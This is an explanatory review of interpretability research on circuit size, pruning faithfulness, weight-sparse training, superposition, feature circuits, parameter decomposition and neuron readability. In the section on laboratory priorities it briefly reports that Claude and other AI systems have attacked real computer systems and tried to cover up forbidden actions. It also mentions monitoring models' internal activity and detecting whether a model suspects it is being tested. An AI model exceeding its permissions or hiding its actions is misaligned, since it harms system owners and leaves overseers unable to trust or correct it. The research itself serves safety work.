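Closing links everywhere affects all of a model's behaviour. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) instead targets one task at a time. In each round, the method cuts the lowest-scoring edges, up to 30 per cent of those left. It then trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to reproduce the original model's predictions through the remaining edges. If accuracy falls by more than 5 percentage points, or perplexity on other text rises by more than 5 per cent, the method undoes the round and tries a smaller cut.

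Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models. The final circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Without adapter training, the same search gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. Of 19 circuits small enough to test every subset of their edges, 11 had no smaller subset that worked.

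On John and Mary sentences, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, and Wang and colleagues had already described the roles of 17 of them. A circuit of the same accuracy in the unmodified model needed 61 heads, including 36 with no documented role. Senthil Kumar says the condensed circuit is a sufficient part of the published mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it. That seems right, since training may have shifted functions from the missing heads to the remaining ones.

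### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested whether the circuits in weight-sparse models accurately describe how those models work. Drori, who did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program for outside researchers, trained two-layer models on simple English stories and pruned them much as Gao and colleagues had, but set excluded nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits.

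The main result mostly held up. On two pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also found four ways in which the circuits could misrepresent the model, even though they looked readable.

**Pruned circuits can perform a task the model doesn't.** The ordinary task is to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, but 30 is still small enough for the circuit to be mistaken for a real finding.

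**Pruned circuits can lose an important attention pattern.** In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit kept none of this head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token, and the circuit doesn't show how the full model's head finds the name. The circuit still gives the right pronoun because the value nodes it kept are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, so a uniform average of their values carries the name's gender.

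**Nodes in a pruned circuit can behave differently in the full model.** One node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit, but its activity in the full model didn't distinguish questions from statements. A researcher who labelled these nodes by their behaviour in the circuit would describe the full model wrongly.

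**Pruned circuits can generalize differently from the full model.** In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. If the two names always differ in gender, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Drori pruned one model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. The full model was right 89 per cent of the time on these sentences and 81 per cent when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences, as that rule would.

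Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and says the results have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. Replacing pruned nodes with zeros may have made the problem worse. Drori thinks using averages instead might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. One reader replied that averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own experiments.

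Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. They argued that unusual internal values should hurt performance far more often than help. That is probably true of a random ablation, but pruning tries many combinations of nodes and keeps the ones that work, so it can select the rare combinations that help, and Drori's nonsense circuit suggests that it does. The bracket counter is less open to this objection because Gao and colleagues confirmed predictions based on it in the unpruned model.

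### Normalisation and cancellation

Layer normalisation is one reason a pruned circuit can score too well. Its rescaling partly offsets the removal of a single head, and it can offset far more when pruning removes most of the nodes. Suppose the full model's residual stream has length 10, and 100 nodes together contribute 5 in the direction of the right answer. After normalisation, that contribution is half of the vector's length. If pruning keeps 10 of those nodes, they contribute 0.5. But if the stream's length has also fallen to 1, their contribution is still half of the vector's length after normalisation, so the 10 nodes appear to contribute as much as all 100 did.

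Drori tested this by saving the scaling factors from the full model and using them in the pruned one. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They also generalized better to same-gender sentences in a model with a residual stream of 3,072 channels, but worse in one with 1,024 channels. Drori still thinks researchers should keep the full model's scaling factors when they prune, but this doesn't solve the whole problem. The difference between the two models could also come from the pruning settings, which Drori tuned separately for each.

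Another reader of the post pointed out a second problem. Pruning can discard nodes that matter if their effects cancel. If two excluded nodes add +3 and −3 to the logit difference, ablating both leaves it unchanged, but ablating only one changes it by 3. The reader proposed ablating varying subsets of the excluded nodes instead of all of them at once, choosing the subsets at random or through an adversarial search for the ones that do the most damage. A circuit would pass only if it works no matter which excluded nodes remain.

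This should also prevent circuits from benefiting from a shortened residual stream, because many of the other nodes stay active. Without limits, the adversary could break a sound circuit by exploiting random noise in particular prompts, so the reader's group restricts it to one subset for a whole batch of prompts. The group developed this method for splitting a model's weights into components, and its value for weight-sparse circuits still needs testing.

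### Is it enough to remove weights afterwards?

Pruning a finished model would take much less compute than training a sparse one. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained vision transformer, retrained it to recover accuracy, and searched for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. To avoid two of the problems above, the search required each circuit to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and prevented normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes beyond their scale in the full model.

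The original model's circuits contained 15 per cent of its nodes on average, and the main pruned models' circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. The pruned models' circuits contained about 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. Without the limit on normalisation, these circuits would have looked smaller than they were.

Gao and colleagues also counted edges when they reported a 16-fold reduction, so part of it could have the same explanation. Drori's replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on most tasks, which suggests that training with sparse weights does more than reduce the number of connections. But Drori's comparison didn't fix the scaling factors, and Drori recommends repeating it with a more faithful pruning method.

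In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead approximate each weight matrix $W$ of a trained model as a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. They replaced every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small this way, fine-tuned the nonzero entries, and compared the result with a sparse model they had trained from scratch. The two predicted text about equally well, but the converted model had used less than 1 per cent as much training text.

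For the John-and-Mary and docstring tasks, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly lowered its score, or even raised it. Removing the converted model's circuits did lower its score on all four tasks. This suggests that sparse training doesn't always produce circuits the model needs, but it isn't a close test of Gao and colleagues' earlier work. About a third of the weights in this sparse model were nonzero, compared with one in a thousand in their sparsest models, and it had no limit on activity.

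### Sparse activity and single weights

Training can also limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Keeping only 11 neurons preserves 95 per cent of that probability. For 15 other prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

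These counts leave out the attention heads, and each circuit explains only one prediction. Removing the 11 neurons left a fifth of the original probability, so other neurons can partly replace them. The researchers chose the circuits by zeroing everything else and adding the neurons that restored the answer, so Drori's concerns about selection apply here too.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, do no pruning. They set one MLP weight to zero in an otherwise intact model and record where its predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight only where the rule applies must undo at least 75 per cent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else must undo at most 25 per cent. The rule must also work on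 new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

One neuron that is active on numbers has separate input weights that matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. This is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe, and it doesn't depend on a pruning method that might produce a spurious circuit. But most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. The rules refer only to nearby tokens, so the method would miss a weight that responds to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. They also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

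## Are the mechanisms of ordinary large models sparse?

Whether the mechanisms are sparse depends on which parts one counts, and on whether one considers a single task or everything the model does. CodeLlama-13B can evaluate logical expressions using 0.03 per cent of its edges. But about half of the attention heads in the Llama 3 models that Nam and colleagues studied helped with mathematics. Li and Subramani also found mostly the same MLP blocks in the circuits for six different tasks.

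Heads and MLP blocks are units that engineers chose, and nothing in training gives each one a single function. Researchers have therefore tried to describe ordinary models in other units, including learned features, pieces of the weights and single neurons, and whether the mechanisms look sparse depends on the unit used.

### More concepts than dimensions

The usual explanation for why computation looks dense in heads and neurons is superposition. A residual stream vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, but the model has to distinguish far more than 768 things (its vocabulary alone has about 50,000 tokens). It can do so by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If concept $i$ has the unit vector $d_i$ and is active with strength $z_i$, then

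$$h = \sum_i z_i d_i, \qquad d_j \cdot h = z_j + \sum_{i \ne j} z_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j) .$$

A component that reads concept $j$ gets the concept's correct strength plus the last sum, which is called interference. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.04$. With 20 other concepts active at strength 1, the interference is typically around 0.16, which is tolerable. With hundreds active, the interference would obscure the signal, so superposition works only if few concepts are active at once.

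A small example shows why the result looks dense. Three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second concept is active, the vector's dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the second concept. Only one of the three concepts is active, yet both of the vector's coordinates are nonzero. If the coordinates are neurons, each responds to several concepts, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

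### Circuits made of features

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to find the concept directions before looking for circuits among them. Marks and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using sparse-autoencoder features as nodes and estimating each one's effect from gradients. An autoencoder never reproduces a vector exactly, so they kept the remainder as an extra node. For choosing a singular or plural verb in Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, whereas recovering half took about 1,500 individual coordinates of the same vectors.

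Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to repair a classifier. The classifier was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had largely learned gender. They found the features it relied on, judged from examples which ones concerned gender, and switched those off. The classifier then did much better on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession, although they had used no such biographies to fix it. The edit required only that the gender features be labeled correctly, not that the circuit be complete.

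Building an attribution graph goes further by replacing the model's MLP blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input through a layer of sparse features. If the attention patterns are also held fixed, features influence one another linearly on a given prompt, and researchers can draw the strongest influences as a graph. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

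These graphs leave a lot unexplained. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) found that a model rebuilt from its best transcoders chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. Each graph therefore includes error nodes to make up the difference, which nobody can interpret. Anthropic's companion study of Haiku reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graphs also don't show why heads attend where they do, which later work on query-key attribution tried to explain. Each graph describes only one prompt, so a small graph doesn't imply that the whole model is simple.

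In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that a transcoder is a different kind of function from the block it imitates. It may produce the right output in a different way, which makes it hard to predict from the transcoder what the real block will do on other texts, or how to change the block's weights to get a desired effect.

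### Splitting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the model's own weights instead. They write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top},$$

where each piece measures the input along one direction $V_c$ and writes along another, $U_c$. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that are in superposition. Leftover terms ensure that everything adds up to the original weights.

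There are many ways to split a matrix like this. Training optimizes for a split in which few pieces matter on any given input and the others can be ablated, wholly or partly, in any combination without changing the output. There are too many combinations to try them all, so an adversarial search looks for the ones that change the output most. This keeps the method from discarding pieces merely because their effects cancel, which is also the purpose of a similar test that a reader proposed for Drori's pruned circuits.

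Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million weights, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and error than transcoders achieve under standard training. Many of the pieces in attention layers span several heads. One query piece and one key piece, for example, together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". So a single head can be too coarse a unit, because it does several jobs, and also too narrow, because it does only part of each. As a proof of concept, they also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

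No one knows whether the method works on a model hundreds of times larger. The researchers also admit that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that a real network has true mechanisms.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire challenged the premise behind most of this work. Cammarata, who helped find the early examples of polysemantic neurons at OpenAI, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread them. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata argues that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

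Another early example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with newer architectural improvements, but with the same size and data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Smaller versions didn't pack unrelated things together either, but had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car.

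The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Much of the remaining mixture seems to come from functions that expand to related patterns. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent.

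Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend heavily on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain part of this large gap, but a more lenient standard may too.

Sceptics object mainly to what Cammarata infers from the labels. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers can explain less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Both Cammarata and Hilton could be right, because knowing when each of a million neurons is active doesn't explain how they work together to produce an answer.

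Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. But making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact. The neurons behind a fact can therefore be interpretable even when there are many of them.

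In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. Their test model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token through a few "experts", which are small alternative MLP blocks. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, raised prediction error by 2.9 per cent.

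That was a single model, so a group publishing as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise. Within each of the four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell with size. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about twenty times as many per token. Larger models therefore leave more neurons to inspect, even though they need a smaller share of them.

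Neurons could be readable even if other parts of the model use superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in the MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors, who also worked on the parameter decomposition, notes that the decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If the neurons held extra mechanisms in superposition, one would expect more pieces than neurons. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one small model.

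Different parts of a transformer may need different units of analysis. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single tool will be best for all of them. Balsam considers MLP blocks already fairly sparse and tractable. For attention, Balsam expects parameter decomposition to work well, and for the residual stream, a method that finds small groups of related directions.

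### Large connections that do nothing

If researchers had readable units, they might hope to read the weights between those units like a program, without running the model on any text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this idea at Anthropic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights.

They calculated virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one unit on another through the residual stream. For the effect of an input token $x$ on the score of a possible next token $y$, the virtual weight is

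$$w_{xy} = u_y \cdot e_x ,$$

where $e_x$ is the token's embedding and $u_y$ is the vector that turns the stream into a logit for $y$. The model has 4,096 tokens, so there are 16.8 million such weights. But they all come from two matrices that hold 2.1 million numbers between them, because the stream has only 256 dimensions. Training can't set each virtual weight separately, and some end up large by accident. Those that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights.

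For example, the model correctly completes ACETYLCHOLIN with "E". The last input token is "IN", and its largest virtual weight points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because other paths lower the score of "utions".

To find such weights, Turner and colleagues used two measures. A weight's helpfulness is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it moves the predictions at all, whether for better or worse:

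$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and $p$ gives the model's probabilities. If a weight adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, its effectiveness on that prompt is about 0.00001. If another adds only 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3, the result is 0.026, some 2,000 times as much. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Ranked by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second.

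Large weights can be informative. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text connect it to the bytes that make up Chinese characters. The largest positive weights of a feature that marks line breaks in code are misleading, however. They come from token positions, but position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. The weights that matter most include negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from responding to those tokens.

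Attention weights can mislead in the same way, because a large weight on the first token may multiply a value close to zero. In both cases the number measures only the strength of one step, and whether that step matters depends on everything else the model computes on real text. Larger models probably have this problem too, since Anthropic had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

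Removing interference didn't make the small model sparse. Written out in full, the model has 331 million virtual weights. Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of them raised perplexity by only about 1 per cent, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by about 7 per cent. But the remaining 15 per cent is still 50 million weights, 17 times as many as the original model has.

A better measure of importance probably wouldn't help much, because almost half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that the top 2.4 per cent of weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights in a single-layer model. They attribute this to the units of analysis rather than the model. For instance, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, one connection between two groups might replace thousands between tokens.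 That is plausible, but nobody has found such a description of this model.

### Is a smaller circuit easier to understand?

Researchers often take simpler features as a sign that a model will also have smaller circuits. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared the two in GPT-2 small. The study trained one copy further on a billion tokens in the ordinary way. It trained another on the same text, but half of the training signal came from versions with token embeddings slightly altered to cause as much error as possible. This adversarial training makes a model more robust, and earlier studies had linked it to less superposition.

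Both copies still chose the right name in over 99 per cent of John and Mary sentences. By the usual indicators, the robust one was simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed its internal vectors with 2.65 per cent less error, and 1,196 features were active at the relevant words, against 1,612 in the standard copy. Elimadi then used EAP-IG to find out how many edges each needed to reach a given faithfulness:

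| Faithfulness | Standard copy: edges | Robust copy: edges |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70 per cent faithfulness, the model with simpler features needs about twice as many edges, and at 95 per cent it needs an eighth as many. Elimadi tried only certain circuit sizes, so the ties are approximate. Every other robust model that qualified for the comparison also had the advantage at high faithfulness. The advantage appeared again with a second training corpus, where the robust models needed between a half and an eighth as many edges.

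Elimadi argues that subgraphs below 85 per cent don't reproduce the behaviour well enough to count as circuits, so only the results at the high end matter. This position is defensible, but many published circuits would fall close to that cutoff, and a researcher testing at a single threshold could have reported either result. The standard copy's 16,000 edges are also half of the graph. EAP-IG sometimes needs several times as many edges as ACDC, so these counts come from one search and may be far above the true minimum.

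Circuit size also varies for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Circuits tended to be larger in larger models, and their size fluctuated during training. Yet the overall algorithm often stayed the same, even when different heads began performing its steps.

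If ten heads copy names instead of three, the same explanation still covers them. A small circuit can be harder to explain if each of its heads does something different, and Drori's circuit for a nonsense task was both small and wrong. A circuit's size is a fair estimate of how many parts someone has to inspect, but not of how well they will understand it. Fewer parts help most when people can describe each part's role and test it on new inputs.

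### What the laboratories decided

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. They measure progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems with a clear result. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

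Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on superposition and attribution graphs, described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring them may require examining their internal activity. Another is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

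These decisions are about which research will be useful soonest, and don't settle whether the mechanisms are sparse. An investigator who wants to know whether a model suspected it was being tested may need one reliable signal from its activations rather than a list of every edge. Anthropic has also kept some basic research on how models think and generalize.

Other researchers still aim for full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* concedes that this might not be possible, but argues that small models are worth understanding completely because they may contain patterns that recur in larger ones. On this view, training sparse models is useful even if the method never scales to the leading systems. How useful depends on how much of what researchers learn from a small model applies to a large one, and the evidence so far is mixed. The algorithms in smaller Pythia models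 often carried over to larger ones, but the number of parts kept growing.

Goodfire's researchers are working on both parameter decomposition and the study of single neurons. Cammarata proposes studying networks directly and using AI agents to run far more experiments on their neurons and circuits than people could by hand. If that works, having a large number of readable parts would be less of an obstacle than it is now, but the agents' explanations would need the same causal tests as people's.
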